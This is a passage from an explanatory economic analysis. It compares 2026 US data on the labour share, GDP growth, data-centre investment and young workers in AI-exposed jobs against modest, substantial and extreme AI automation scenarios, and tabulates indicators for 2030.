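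The labour share fell by 1.6 percent, or about 0.9 percentage points, over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). That is more than the entire fall by 2030 in the modest scenario. But in the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI can't explain all of it. Over the same twelve months, the model's curves show AI lowering the labour share by less than 0.1 points in the modest scenario, about 0.3 in the substantial and about 0.6 in the extreme.

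The share was also falling long before companies used AI. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has fallen by an average of 0.4 points a year since then. Inflation may explain part of the latest fall, because when prices rise faster than pay, companies keep more of each sale until pay catches up. Over the past year, hourly wages rose by 3 percent while prices rose by 3.7 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

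Employees' pay and benefits alone make up an even lower share, 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of that income. This measure leaves out the self-employed, so it isn't comparable with the scenarios' 60 percent.

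Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). Unemployment fell anyway, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people that month. It shrank by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, calls the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Slow pay growth is evidence against this view, because employers who can't find workers normally raise pay.

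### Output from AI and demand from data centres

GDP includes a data centre as soon as it is built, even if no one uses the AI there. In Anthropic's model, AI raises GDP only by doing work, so growth from data-centre construction is not evidence for any of the scenarios.

Much of the recent growth comes from investment. BEA names investment as the main reason growth sped up in the third quarter, and Brown attributes the upward revision to AI data centres, software and consumer spending. Rainey says AI investment helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

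Imports reduce the effect on GDP. If a company buys $10 billion of servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion, but so do imports, which BEA subtracts when it calculates GDP. The purchase therefore adds nothing to US GDP, although constructing the data centre and connecting it to power do add to it.

The five largest investors in AI plan to spend about $370 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to 1.2 percent of GDP. If half of the increase goes on imports and the rest doesn't displace other spending, a rough estimate is that the increase would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth, twice the amount by which growth over the past year exceeded the no-AI path. The true figure may be lower, since these companies also build abroad, but the investment boom could easily account for all of the excess growth.

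Spending on data centres also adds to growth only while it is rising. If the five companies spent as much in 2028 as in 2027, their investment would contribute nothing to growth that year, and a cut would reduce it. The boom may lower the labour share for a while, because companies that sell scarce chips keep much of the price as profit.

Productivity is a better guide to AI's effect on output, because construction adds to hours worked as well as to output. Newsroom America reports that manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter. The gains in business as a whole therefore came mostly from other industries, including the services that employ most cognitive workers. This would be expected if AI were starting to help, but service companies also get more output from the same staff when demand is strong.

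### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Studies of particular groups of workers can find effects too small to show up in national totals. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The three economists first reported such a gap, of 13 percent, in 2025. For that paper, they used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, and compared employment in more and less exposed occupations within the same firms. This comparison rules out causes that affect the whole firm equally, such as losing a big customer.

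The 19 percent gap widens when young people lose work in the most exposed jobs, but also when they find more work in less exposed ones, for example in care homes, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of their most exposed jobs disappeared. Even if the whole gap were lost jobs, the total would be small. People aged 22 to 25 make up roughly 8 percent of US workers. If a fifth of them would normally work in the most exposed jobs, a 19 percent shortfall is about 0.3 percent of total employment, or half a percent of cognitive employment. Half a percent is also the whole fall in cognitive employment between mid-2026 and 2030 in the modest scenario.

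The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that French employers' permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers hired fewer young people even for jobs with little exposure to AI.

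These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measure different things. Hiring reacts before headcount does, since an employer can stop recruiting graduates while keeping its existing staff. French employers have particular reason to adjust this way because dismissing permanent staff is difficult and expensive. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with a large effect of AI. If hiring falls in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, the most likely cause is a weak market for young workers in general. AI could still have an additional effect, but it would have to be fairly small.

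Timing is another reason for doubt. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, just after central banks had raised interest rates sharply and shortly before technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, cut staff. Software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, and the rate rises and layoffs hit them hard. Comparing jobs within firms doesn't remove this problem, since a company short of money may cut new software projects first. Few US firms used AI in 2023, so any gap that had opened by then probably had other causes. AI is a more plausible cause of the widening since 2025.

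The results also depend on the measure of exposure. Yin and Ogut found that reweighting Claude's usage data to match the workforce removed most of the apparent link between exposure and employment. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed jobs as mixed. Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced some entry-level hiring, but they don't show that it has reduced employment overall.

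### Why calm totals do not favour the modest scenario

Korinek and colleagues give two explanations for the small effects on the labour market so far. Either the economy is in the modest scenario, or it is at the very beginning of a more extreme one. Low unemployment does little to favour the modest scenario, because the others predict nearly the same for 2026. Across the scenarios, the share of labour's tasks done by AI in January 2027 ranges from 1.6 to 2.6 percent.

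The paper's approximate equation and S-curves imply that AI would have added about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth over the past year in the modest scenario, 0.5 in the substantial scenario and 1.2 in the extreme scenario. Actual growth was 2.3 percent, 0.3 points above the no-AI path, which at first sight favours the modest scenario.

But the no-AI path assumes that the labour force grows by a third of a percent a year, and it shrank. The fall in unemployment roughly offset this, so employment hardly changed. Without AI, growth of 1.67 percent in output per worker would then have raised GDP by only about 1.6 percent. This leaves 0.7 points to explain, which is more than AI adds in the substantial scenario, but data-centre construction could explain nearly all of it. Each of these corrections is about as large as the difference between the modest and substantial scenarios, so this year's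 GDP can't show which is closer to the truth. It is only weak evidence against the extreme scenario.

### Signs that would tell the scenarios apart

The table gives the value of each sign at the start of 2030 and the agency that publishes the data.

| Sign | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | BEA, quarterly |
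| TFP growth over the past year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% | BLS, yearly |
| Labour share in the BLS series | 53.4% | 52.8% | 49.5% | 38.6% | BLS, quarterly |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026, relative to the labour force | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% | BLS, monthly |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | BLS, monthly |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | BLS, monthly |
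| Pay in other occupations relative to cognitive pay, change due to AI | 0 | +1% | +6% | +51% | BLS, quarterly |

Each value in the labour share row is the BLS figure for mid-2026, about 53.4 percent, minus that scenario's fall in percentage points. The other rows come from the paper or follow directly from its results.

Changes in unemployment matter more than its level. The model's normal rate of 3.8 percent is lower than the official average for 2025, which was a little over 4 percent, so November's 4.0 percent doesn't mean that the economy has gone beyond the modest scenario. The overall rate is also a poor way to tell the modest and substantial scenarios apart. It was about 4.5 percent in late 2025, almost as high as in the substantial scenario in 2030, with little sign that AI was the cause. And if displaced office workers retire or stop looking for work, the rate may not rise at all.

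In the substantial scenario, hiring for cognitive jobs should fall first, because employers can shrink their staff by leaving some vacancies unfilled. Job openings would fall and office workers would take longer to find work before layoffs rose noticeably. The studies of young workers fit this sequence, although a weak job market would produce the same pattern.

Cognitive employment and unemployment should change next. The fall in employment would be easiest to see in cognitive jobs' share of all jobs, which is about 62 percent now and would drop to 60 percent by 2030 in the substantial scenario and 53 percent in the extreme one. Relative pay would probably react more slowly, because employers rarely cut wages outright.

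The labour share starts to fall as soon as AI automates tasks, but it also changes for other reasons, so a fall is hard to interpret. Between mid-2026 and January 2028, AI lowers the share by about 0.1 points in the modest scenario, 0.8 in the substantial and 3 in the extreme. The BLS series fell by 0.9 points in the past year alone, so only the effect in the extreme scenario would stand out by January 2028.

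### Recessions and revised data

Anthropic's economists acknowledge that other shocks could obscure the early signals, as Brown reported in September. The most obvious is a recession, which would reduce GDP growth, possibly hiding AI's contribution to output, and raise unemployment, which could be mistaken for AI displacing workers. The labour share often rises early in a recession because profits fall faster than pay, and this could hide a fall caused by AI.

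Unemployment by occupation would help to distinguish a recession from the effects of AI. Recessions usually raise unemployment more among construction and factory workers than among managers and professionals. In the substantial and extreme scenarios, unemployment rises among cognitive workers and falls among everyone else. A slump in data-centre building would be harder to interpret, because it could put both builders and software engineers out of work while other companies kept using more AI.

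Revisions to quarterly growth can mislead even in a calm year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4 percent, then at 0.7 and 0.5 percent, according to its *GDP Price Index* (2026). The figure now stands at 0.2 percent. BEA later raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. Changes of this size in a single quarter's annual rate have a much smaller effect on growth over a full year, which is another reason to use yearly figures.

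Changes in the labour share are small, so they need more care to interpret. In September, the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8 percent, reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The first figure for the third quarter was 53.0 percent, so the share seemed to have risen. But BLS had meanwhile revised its earlier data, and its index now implies about 53.4 percent for the second quarter. On consistent figures, the labour share fell by about 0.4 percentage points between the two quarters.
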